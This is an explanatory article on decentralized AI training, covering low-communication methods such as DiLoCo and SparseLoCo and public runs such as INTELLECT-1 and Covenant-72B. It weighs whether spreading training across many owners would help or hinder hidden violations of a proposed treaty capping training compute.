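# Decentralized AI training across many compute owners, and whether it helps or hinders evasion of a treaty

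## Training limits, chip thresholds and the two opposing arguments

Decentralized AI training means training one AI model on computers in different places, with different owners, over ordinary internet connections. Developers have trained most large models inside single data centers, where thousands of specialized chips exchange data at very high speed. Several proposals for an international treaty on AI rely on this concentration. Data centers of that size are hard to hide, so states could check on one another by finding them and monitoring what happens inside. Training methods that tolerate slow connections put this approach in doubt, because a developer could spread the same work over many small sites. But many sites also need many people, any of whom might report the run. It is an open question which effect would matter more under a treaty that limits large training runs.

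### Why compute is the target

Training adjusts a model's weights, its internal numerical values, through an enormous number of small arithmetic operations called FLOPs. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOPs, known as training compute. Governments worry about what a model can do, so the natural rule would be to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for limiting compute, which is at least easy to define and measure.

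Compute also leaves physical traces. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power draw of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, which is roughly what 80,000 households consume. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. A monitor can therefore count chips as they leave the factory and look for sites that house large numbers of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) judges that monitors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip), provided nobody is trying to conceal them. The chance of detection drops sharply below that size.

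According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training limit works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and any model that can be trained below the limit remains harmless. Better algorithms gradually weaken the second condition. Training across many sites threatens the first, because the chips no longer need to be in one place. Kryś and colleagues stress that this does not reduce the total compute, so an evader still needs the same number of chips.

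### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that believes superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that halts progress toward artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. They describe the articles as illustrative and the numbers as best guesses, but the numbers are precise enough to test, and later work on evasion has focused mostly on testing them.

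The draft has one set of limits for training runs and another for chips. States would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques from an approved list. Anyone could train freely below 10^22. Further training of existing models would be banned above a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, because many of these models have public weights that nobody can recall. The 10^24 ceiling is low by industry standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024, took about three times as much compute. The drafters chose this ceiling partly as a buffer, since better algorithms keep raising what a model of a given size can do.

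For chips, each state would have 120 days to locate every "covered chip cluster" and bring it into declared facilities that inspectors can enter. In the original definition this is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents. That is the registration threshold, and hardware of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips form a networked cluster on any one of three grounds:

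- they stand in the same place;
- the bandwidth between the separate machines adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s);
- their owners have networked them "to perform workloads together".

The chip threshold protects the training ban only as long as small clusters cannot usefully combine. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in an 8-bit number format, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations in a week and 10^24 in two years, so an owner who stays just under the registration threshold would find it impractical to break the training ban alone. But two such clusters working as one would need only a year to reach 10^24, and 24 would need about a month, ignoring losses from slow connections.

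MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) recounts that the drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it was slower than the links between machines in AI data centers but faster than almost any connection to a home or ordinary building. Developers at the time considered consumer internet impractically slow for training, but that view has not held up well. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts standard data-center links at 400 Gbit/s or more, but notes that low-communication methods such as DiLoCo could in theory train large models over less than 100 Mbit/s, a 250th of the speed in the draft.

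The draft has always prohibited scattered training, since the third ground covers joint work at any speed, but violations are hard to prove. An owner may keep sixteen chips in a back room without registering them and, if an inspector finds them, can deny that they belong to anything larger. MIRI has since added a memory limit to the definition, which makes such a scheme more expensive. Scher and colleagues thought sites with 10,000 chips would be relatively easy to find, were unsure about sites with 1,000, and expected real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

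### Duties in law, bans in proposals

Laws already in force use the same measure but are less strict. As Rahman summarizes them, the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires developers who train above 10^26 FLOP to be transparent about their models and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. Developers who cross either threshold take on these duties but can keep training, so they have less reason to hide a run than they would under a ban, when they would have to hide it or give it up.

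Other treaty proposals set the ban at different points. Koopmanschap and Barten compare these proposals, including *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

| Text | Status | Line (FLOP) | Consequence above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
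| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^24 | Ban |
| *Building the Pause Button* | Proposal | 10^25 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25 | Safety evaluations, red-teaming |
| California SB 53 | Law | 10^26 | Transparency, incident reports |
| *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | Proposals | 10^25 | License |
| *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | Proposals | 10^27 | Ban |

The thresholds in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, which affects how hard each ban is to evade. Someone breaking a ban at 10^27 would have to scatter and explain far more hardware than someone breaking one at 10^24.

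No treaty that limits training is in force in December 2026, and none appears to be under formal negotiation. The closest governments have come was the meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington on September 25, which ended without a binding agreement. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two sides agreed only to continue an "AI dialogue" and to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents. The leaders of Norway, Canada, France and Finland want a global system of controls, but *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, called their plan nascent. The commitments discussed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) came from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and bind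 no state. In November, *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that a five-year cycle of talks on AI safety had brought no progress. Because there has not yet been a treaty of this kind to evade, evidence on evasion has to come from simulations, public training runs and other fields.

### One owner, a few owners, many owners

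Writers do not use "distributed" and "decentralized" consistently. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a policy newsletter essay, uses "decentralized training" to mean one developer training a model across several data centers. Kryś and colleagues call that "distributed training" and reserve "decentralised" for runs on hardware from a community of contributors with no central coordinating entity.

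Their criterion is coordination, and actual runs do not fit it neatly. They count INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained with many contributors, as decentralized, but they also note that no training protocol is fully decentralized yet. Ownership is the more useful criterion for judging who might expose a run, because a coordinator may direct every step of the training and still have no power to silence the people who own the machines.

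If training runs are classified by ownership, a distributed run is one in which a single organization controls all the sites. Leading companies do this openly. OpenAI used several data centers for GPT-4.5, as Google did for Gemini 1.5. The people involved are the owner's employees and suppliers, and an owner who wants to hide a run can choose them carefully. The evader in Rahman's simulations is this kind of owner, a well-resourced developer who runs many small sites. The resulting cost and hardware figures therefore apply to one owner with many sites, and are of little use for predicting how many unrelated participants would behave.

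A few owners bound by contract are a different case. A developer might rent chips from several cloud companies and give each a share of the training run small enough to avoid attention, a practice that Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Each company is then a separate compute owner, with its own lawyers and penalties to fear. But it may not know that it is part of a larger run, in which case it would have no violation to report.

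In a truly decentralized run, the hardware belongs to many independent owners who may never have met. Some of these runs admit only contributors an organizer has approved. Others are permissionless, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware may join, including an inspector.

### Self-reporting and leniency

Self-reporting is the disclosure of a violation by someone who took part in it. It amounts to a confession, whereas an outsider can pass on a tip at little legal risk. The standard remedy is leniency, in which the authority promises reduced punishment, or none, to a participant who reports the violation. Often the promise covers only the first to come forward, so a participant who waits may lose the exemption to a partner and face the full penalty. Competition authorities use this form of leniency against cartels. Leniency differs from a reward, such as the 10 to 30 percent of any resulting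 penalty that the US Securities and Exchange Commission offers its informants, and from protection against reprisals. The agreement by Scher and colleagues is strong on protection. Its Article X provides for confidential channels, forbids dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation against informants, and offers them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues mention payment as an option but caution that it may look like paying citizens to defect on their own countries. They include no leniency clause, so a compute owner who joined a banned run and later wanted to report it could not tell from the text what punishment they would still face for joining.

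### Hidden sites and potential informants

One argument is that decentralized training helps evasion by making large clusters harder to detect. Rahman argues that if a developer splits a very large cluster into nodes (groups of chips at one place) that are each smaller than the registration threshold, heat and electricity use no longer reveal it, and monitors have to rely on network traffic and in-person visits. Even if monitors find a node, they may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training run. The Hyperdimensional essay had made a similar point about customer checks at data centers. If a rule applies only above a certain amount of compute per facility, an evader also knows how small to make each node.

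The opposing argument, which Rahman also makes in an appendix on countermeasures, is that decentralized training hinders evasion because it involves more people. Somebody has to buy, install and maintain the hardware at every site, and each of those workers could report it, so the risk of exposure grows with the number of nodes. A centralized run could in principle use a small team in one secure building. MIRI goes further and expects a scattered run to need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one, so no evader could be sure everyone would stay silent.

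That estimate looks too high. In the simulations that Rahman published a month later, the cheapest illicit runs use from 2 nodes, for a run of 10^24 FLOP, to 4,706, for one of 10^26. With two nodes, a handful of trusted people could do all the work, so the argument that informants would expose the run is very weak. With several thousand, informants become a serious obstacle, at least where workers can safely talk to outsiders. The number of nodes an evader needs depends first on how well the nodes can train together over a slow connection.

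## How nodes train one model over slow connections

Nodes that train one model together have to synchronize their copies of it, and each synchronization requires them to send one another a very large amount of data. Low-communication methods reduce this traffic by synchronizing less often, sending less data each time, or both. The best of them need less than a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, but they tend to produce a slightly worse model, and the loss in quality grows with the number of nodes.

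### Why ordinary training needs fast links

At each training step, the software runs the model on a batch of text and measures its error, called the loss, in predicting each token (a word or piece of a word). It then calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Large runs repeat this step tens of thousands of times or more.

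The usual way to spread the work is data-parallel training. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, known as a replica, and processes a different part of the batch. The replicas then average their gradients. With M replicas, weights θ, and a learning rate γ that sets the size of the shift, the simplest form of one step is

θ ← θ − γ × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

where g₁ is the gradient from replica 1, and so on. Every replica applies the same average, so they all stay identical, and the result matches what one very large machine would have produced. But no replica can begin its next step until it has exchanged one number for every weight in the model. Inside a data center this takes a fraction of a second. Over the internet it can take many minutes, and the chips sit idle for almost all of that time.

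### DiLoCo

In DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, each node trains alone for hundreds of steps before it exchanges anything. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the idea from federated learning, a family of methods for training on data that stay on many separate devices. One round has five stages, shown here for k nodes:

1. Every node copies the shared weights: θᵢ ← θ.
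2. Each node takes H inner steps on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, and sends nothing.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result is its pseudo-gradient: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. An outer optimizer uses this average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

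If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ from θ, the new shared weights would be the plain average of all the nodes' weights. Douillard and colleagues tried this and got poor results. They had more success with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of past averages:

v ← βv + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βv)

Here α is the outer learning rate and β sets how much of the past total carries over. Changes that recur across rounds build up in v, while changes that cancel out fade. DiLoCo has two optimizers, one running inside each node at every step and one running across the nodes once every H steps.

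In the main experiment, eight nodes trained a model of 150 million parameters (another word for weights), communicating only once every 500 steps. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training and another 64,000 with DiLoCo, the model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity is a version of the loss, and lower is better. Ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of data reached 15.30 with 500 times as much communication. Making the updates one after another on a single node reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

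Raising H from 50 inner steps to 1,000 cut communication twentyfold and raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Nodes could also drop out or join during training without much harm. However, the models were very small, with at most 400 million parameters. The method was also limited in practice because each exchange still involved every weight at once and the slowest node held up all the others.

### The arithmetic of one exchange

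The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from late 2024. Each node of eight H100s took 100 inner steps in about 38 minutes, and the links between nodes ran at 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s. The nodes rounded each number in the pseudo-gradient to 8 bits before sending it, so a complete pseudo-gradient was 80 gigabits.

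The nodes formed a ring to average their pseudo-gradients. Each node cuts its pseudo-gradient into pieces and passes them to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes on the sum. After one lap, every piece has been summed across all nodes, and a second lap distributes the totals. With N nodes, each one sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the pseudo-gradient. With INTELLECT-1's peak of 14 nodes, that is about 149 gigabits per node, and it approaches 160 as more nodes join. The traffic per node therefore hardly depends on the number of nodes, but the slowest link limits the speed of the whole ring.

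Sending 160 gigabits takes 40 seconds at 4 Gbit/s and 320 seconds at 0.5 Gbit/s. The measured median times were 103 seconds when all nodes were in the United States, 382 seconds with Europe added, and 469 seconds with Asia added too. The longest time is well above the calculated range, and Jaghouar and colleagues blame unreliable connections and the private network software that linked the nodes, which became a bottleneck between continents. Even so, the chips spent 83 percent of their time computing in the worst case and 96 percent in the best.

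Ordinary data-parallel training would have been impractical on the same links. Using 32-bit numbers, each node would have to exchange about 640 gigabits after every step, or every 23 seconds of computing. At 4 Gbit/s, each exchange would take 160 seconds, and the chips would be busy about 12 percent of the time. At 0.5 Gbit/s, it would take more than 21 minutes, and the chips would be busy less than 2 percent of the time. The fastest data-center links, at 3.2 terabits per second, would take 0.2 seconds. INTELLECT-1 cut total traffic 400-fold by exchanging once every 100 inner steps, which reduced it by a factor of 100, and by rounding the numbers, which reduced it by another factor of 4.

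A node needs about 28 Gbit/s to move 640 gigabits in the 23 seconds of a single step, which is why 25 Gbit/s looked like a sensible limit in the MIRI draft treaty. But a node that spreads 160 gigabits over 38 minutes needs an average of only 70 Mbit/s, and many home connections are fast enough for that.

Nodes training a larger model send more data per exchange, but each step also takes longer. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston et al., 2025) simulates training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 20 seconds of computing per step. Keeping the chips busy just half the time required 324 Gbit/s with ordinary training, 4.3 Gbit/s with DiLoCo when nodes exchanged data every 100 steps, and 1.7 Gbit/s when they did so every 300.

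### Overlapping the exchange with computation

INTELLECT-1 did not spread its traffic over the 38 minutes. It sent everything after the chips had finished computing, and the chips then sat idle until the exchange ended. Streaming DiLoCo, described in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025), removes most of this waiting. It divides the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanges them at staggered times. Each fragment still goes H steps between exchanges, but the peak load on the link falls, by a factor of eight for a 24-layer model.

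The nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the average arrives, the node's own weights have changed, so the node blends the two. Delaying the average by up to ten inner steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent. Streaming DiLoCo sends each number in only 4 bits, with no measurable harm to the model.

On an idealized network, ordinary training of a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens would take an estimated 0.67 hours with unlimited bandwidth but 109 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link. Streaming DiLoCo would take an estimated 0.88 hours over the same link. It exchanged 1.1 terabytes instead of 441, and in real training its final loss was practically the same as that of ordinary training (2.66 against 2.67). The main experiments used only two replicas, and Douillard and colleagues call scaling to more replicas the most pressing open problem.

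### Sending only the largest changes

Most entries in a pseudo-gradient are small, so nodes could also save bandwidth by sending only the large ones. Douillard and colleagues found that leaving out some of the values in Streaming DiLoCo damaged the model much more than rounding did. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, suspect that the outer momentum causes this damage because it preserves the directions of the few large values that are sent, which come to dominate later updates.

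Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the shared momentum and gives every node an error buffer e instead. After its inner steps, a node does the following:

- it adds its new pseudo-gradient to what remains of the buffer: e ← βe + Δᵢ;
- it picks out the largest entries of e, rounds them to 2 bits each, and sends them;
- it subtracts what it sent from e and keeps the rest for the next round.

With error feedback, a node keeps the changes it has not sent in a buffer. A small change that keeps pointing in the same direction accumulates there until it is large enough to send, so most of the information is delayed rather than lost. The buffer also has much of the effect that momentum had in DiLoCo, because it carries past changes forward.

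SparseLoCo picks the largest entries separately within each block of 4,096 weights. Each value a node sends takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to mark its position, so sending 64 values from a block would take 896 bits. Sending the whole block in 32-bit numbers would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. A more compact code for the positions saves somewhat more. These savings are in addition to those from exchanging only once every H steps.

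In a test with eight replicas of a 512-million-parameter model and 15 inner steps, SparseLoCo sent 17 megabytes per exchange and reached a loss of 2.70. DiLoCo sent 512 megabytes and reached 2.76, while ordinary training reached 2.69. SparseLoCo's result depends heavily on which values it sends. When Sarfi and colleagues sent the same number of values chosen at random, the loss rose to 2.98.

Sarfi and colleagues also measured exchanges over the real internet. With 20 participants and a model of 70 billion parameters, an exchange took 70 seconds on average, and the test node never uploaded at more than 110 Mbit/s. Covenant-72B, the largest public run of this kind that they knew of, used the same method. Because each node picks different entries, nodes can no longer pass compact running sums around a ring without extra work. In the deployed system, every node uploads one small message and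 downloads everyone else's, so each node's incoming traffic grows with the number of participants. They handled this by routing the messages through a commercial cloud storage service.

### Letting nodes run at their own speed

The methods described so far assume that nodes keep roughly the same pace. But a scattered run would probably have to use whatever hardware its owners could get, including older chips and machines that fail. In April 2026, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google published a version of DiLoCo for such conditions in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They replace the direct exchange between nodes with a central program, the syncer, that holds the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors.

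The syncer collects one fragment of the model at a time. It waits for updates from a minimum number of nodes, which can be as low as one, and then waits briefly for others that are nearly ready. It gives more weight to nodes that have processed more text since their last exchange. Slow or broken nodes miss the round, and the others continue without them. A node that returns after a long absence copies the current state from a healthy one.

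The team tested this by simulating frequent hardware failures during training. With 1.2 million simulated chips, each failing about once a year, a chip fails more than once a minute. Ordinary training that could adapt to lost chips did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight nodes. In another test, half the nodes used one generation of Google's TPU chips and half used another, with speed differences of 18 percent or more. When every node had to wait for the slowest one, useful time fell to 84 percent. Without that rule, it stayed at 100 percent, and the model scored about as well.

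The bandwidth figures, which are the most relevant to a treaty, come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model training across eight data centers at one second per step. To keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, ordinary training needs 198 Gbit/s, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbit/s with 16-bit numbers and 0.84 Gbit/s with 4-bit numbers. If a step takes five seconds, which is more realistic for slow nodes, the 4-bit figure drops to 0.17 Gbit/s. In a real test of Decoupled DiLoCo, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States at about the same speed as with all the chips in one data center. Ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower.

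All eight groups belonged to Google, however, so the run was distributed rather than decentralized. Decoupled DiLoCo tolerates slow or absent nodes, but it was not designed for nodes whose owners might send false updates, and someone still has to operate the syncer.

### Splitting the model itself

Every variant of DiLoCo requires each node to hold the whole model. For each weight, a node typically stores the weight itself and two numbers used by the AdamW optimizer. At 32 bits each, that makes 12 bytes per weight, or 1,200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A node just below the registration threshold in the MIRI draft could therefore barely hold such a model, although lower precision or moving data into ordinary computer memory would let it hold a larger one. This is why the memory limit that MIRI later added makes evasion more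 expensive.

The alternative is to split the model by layers. One node holds the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. For each token, a node passes its intermediate results (activations) to the next node, and gradients return along the same path. No node has to store the entire model, but the nodes must communicate constantly.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers could be divided among eight nodes of 16 H100s each, so that each node holds about 8.75 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a node running at the 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second assumed earlier can process about 300,000 tokens a second. If each layer passes on 8,192 16-bit numbers per token, the node has to send about 40 Gbit/s forward and receive as much in gradients. That exceeds the 25 Gbit/s in the draft treaty and is far beyond ordinary internet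 connections.

SWARM parallelism, which Ryabinin and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one attempt to make splitting a model across nodes practical. It assigns several nodes to each group of layers and sends work to whichever is available, so a slow or failed node does not break the chain. It also exploits the square-cube law. Douillard and colleagues explain that multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes on the order of n³ operations, while the data to send grow only as n². Wider models therefore do more computing for every number they transmit, which makes the network less of a bottleneck.

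*Protocol Models* (2025), by Ramasinghe and colleagues at Pluralis Research, compresses the activations and gradients. The method restricts them to a small set of directions fixed in advance, so the next node can reconstruct the full values. Its developers report compressing data up to 100-fold and training over 80 Mbit/s links. A 100-fold reduction would lower the 40 Gbit/s in the example above to 0.4 Gbit/s.

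Splitting a model across nodes is more fragile than DiLoCo. A DiLoCo node can lose its connection for half an hour and keep doing useful work, whereas a node holding part of a split model stops as soon as its neighbors do. Developers can combine the two approaches by splitting the model among a few nearby nodes and running DiLoCo between such groups. This would let small nodes train a large model, but the nodes in each group would need good, steady connections to one another.

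### Why reinforcement learning needs less exchange

All the methods above concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers often takes most of the computing, and the machines that write them do not need to exchange gradients.

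Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, by splitting the work between outside contributors and a separate group of training nodes. Contributors around the world downloaded the current weights, generated answers and sent them back. The training nodes used the answers to update the model, and relay servers passed the new weights to the contributors. The design was asynchronous, so contributors kept generating answers with weights a few updates old while the next version was on its way.

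At 16 bits per weight, a full copy of such a model is 512 gigabits, which takes about 17 minutes to download at 0.5 Gbit/s. Contributors send back very little data, because a million tokens of text is only a few megabytes. They also need much less memory, since running the model requires about 64 gigabytes for the weights, compared with 384 gigabytes for the weights and optimizer data in training. Contributors do not depend on one another, so a slow one does not delay the others.

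Reinforcement learning still needs a pretrained model to start from, and INTELLECT-2 used an existing open one. But further training of open models, which the MIRI draft caps separately, is the easiest kind of training to distribute. Only the model updates still need well-connected chips or a method like DiLoCo.

### What additional replicas cost

Needing less bandwidth would help an evader little if the model were much worse. The best evidence on this comes from Charles and colleagues, who trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with one to eight replicas and compared them with models trained the ordinary way on the same total amount of data. The replicas synchronized every 30 steps.

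For a model of 35 million parameters, training with eight replicas gave a loss 3.9 percent higher than ordinary training. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was only 1.1 percent higher. With four replicas, the gap fell from 2.0 to 0.3 percent over the same range. With two replicas, the loss was slightly lower than in ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters and above.

Percentage differences in loss are hard to interpret, but the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to their ordinary runs allows a rough conversion into compute. In that fit, loss falls with the number of parameters N as N^−0.095. Compute grows as N² because the amount of data grows in proportion to N. A 1.1 percent higher loss is therefore equivalent to using about a fifth less compute, which an evader with eight nodes could tolerate.

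The penalty persisted when Charles and colleagues trained larger models with four replicas, although the fitted curves imply that it disappears in large models. The curves for four replicas and ordinary training cross at around 4 billion parameters, but the measured loss with four replicas was still 0.18 percent higher at that size and 0.29 percent higher at 10 billion. The researchers had not tuned the settings for these two sizes as thoroughly as for the smaller ones, so the small rise between the two sizes may mean little.

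Results with more replicas are less encouraging. Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model with up to 32 replicas, again keeping the total amount of data fixed. The table gives the increase in loss over ordinary training, calculated from their results, with SparseLoCo at its best setting in each case.

| Inner steps (H) | Method | 8 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | DiLoCo | 2.6% | 4.8% |
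| 15 | SparseLoCo | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| 50 | DiLoCo | 4.5% | 8.9% |
| 50 | SparseLoCo | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| 100 | DiLoCo | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | SparseLoCo | 4.8% | 12.3% |

Adding replicas and exchanging less often both raise the loss, and doing both raises it most. This is a problem for an evader, who would want many small nodes with little traffic between them. By the same rough conversion as before, a 9 percent increase in loss would waste about five-sixths of the compute. The experiment probably overstates the problem for large runs, because the model was small and the training short. With 100 inner steps and eight replicas, it included only about 24 exchanges, compared with roughly 900 in INTELLECT-1.

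Part of the penalty arises because averaging shrinks the nodes' updates. Decoupled DiLoCo found that pseudo-gradients from different nodes are almost at right angles to one another. The average of M pseudo-gradients therefore has only about 1/√M of their original length, so the shared model moves less in each round as nodes are added. The researchers corrected for this by averaging lengths and directions separately. With 16 nodes and a 2-billion-parameter model, the correction raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5, close to the 55.1 of ordinary training. On image tests, it raised the score from 28.2 to 33.6, still well short of the 38.2 of ordinary training.

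The original DiLoCo experiments used up to 64 replicas without a clear drop in quality, but each added replica brought its own data and compute. Going from 8 to 64 replicas multiplied the compute by eight and improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, so an evader who added nodes this way would have gained almost nothing. Larger models seem to tolerate more replicas, but none of these experiments combines a very large model with more than a few dozen replicas, so any estimate for hundreds or thousands of nodes is an extrapolation.

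## What public decentralized runs have achieved

Since 2024, several groups have publicly trained language models on hardware from many owners. The largest, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters and used almost half the compute at which the MIRI draft's ban would start. The organizers had no reason to hide their runs, so the runs are good evidence of how well the methods work and how many owners take part, but not of whether a banned run could stay secret.

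The compute figures in the table are estimates based on six operations per parameter per token. INTELLECT-2 has no compute figure because it improved an existing model through reinforcement learning. A dash marks a missing number.

| Run | Parameters | Training data | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Contributors | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | 30 | By approval |
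| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | 285,000 tasks | – | Central cluster and outside machines | 18 named | Open, for writing answers |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | – | By approval |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 135 B200s on average | At least 70 | Open |

All three pretraining runs would have needed advance approval under the MIRI draft.

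### Runs with approved contributors

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days, from October 10 to November 22, 2024. The run started with four nodes of eight H100s each and grew to 14 nodes, in as many as eight data centers on three continents. Thirty companies and individuals supplied the machines, though never all at once. The team added a node every few days, and the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while the new node downloaded the current model. The run usually survived the loss of a node, but when four of 12 dropped out at once, the team had to go back to a saved copy.

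INTELLECT-1 was about as good as its compute would suggest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it answered 37.5 percent of questions correctly, where guessing gives 25. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which were trained on the same amount of text in the ordinary way, scored 35.1 and 46.9 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, INTELLECT-1 did worse than both. In a survey of the field, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research organization Epoch AI compared it with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time with similar compute, and found the two about equally capable.

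Consilience 40B used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, with worse results. Its developer, Nous Research, had tested its method on a 15-billion-parameter model in 2024 and then built a network called Psyche for larger runs. Programs on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, coordinate the nodes, but Nous Research decided who could contribute. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a saved version of the model scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing, and scored below INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests used. The paper describes the run as still in progress, so a finished model might have done better. Nous Research presented the run mainly as a test of whether training at this size would work over the internet.

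### Covenant-72B

The company Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware join its run and rewarded contributors through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for computing work. It expected each contributor to bring at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip that is a little more than twice as fast as an H100. Eight B200s are about 18 H100-equivalents, just over the registration threshold in the MIRI draft. An INTELLECT-1 node had eight H100s, which is half the threshold.

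Because anyone could join, contributors might submit useless or copied work to collect the reward, a problem INTELLECT-1 had largely avoided. A program called a validator therefore scored contributors in every round. It applied a contributor's pseudo-gradient to the model and measured whether the loss on a small sample of text fell. It also compared the improvement on that contributor's assigned data with the improvement on other data. If the loss fell more on the other data, the contributor had probably not done the assigned work, and the score turned negative. The validator then picked at most 20 contributions for the shared update, and the software limited how much any one of them could change the model.

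On average, 24.4 contributors were active, and the update included work from 16.9 of them. Lidin and colleagues report that at least 70 took part over the whole run. They call this a lower bound because they counted network identities, which can pass from one owner to another. But one owner could also hold several identities, so the number of owners might be below 70.

The software allowed 20 minutes of computing per round, and the exchange took another 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. With 17 contributors, a round covered about 200 million tokens. At that rate the whole run would take around 80 days without interruptions. Participation was lower than planned, and Covenant AI had to stretch the training schedule to reach its target amount of text. The company also changed the outer learning rate late in the run, when progress slowed. Anyone could join or leave,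 but Covenant AI made the important decisions about training.

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with the two earlier decentralized models and with two of similar size trained in ordinary data centers, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The scores below are the percentages of questions answered correctly when the prompt included no worked examples, which is why INTELLECT-1 scores lower on MMLU here than in its developers' own test.

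| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
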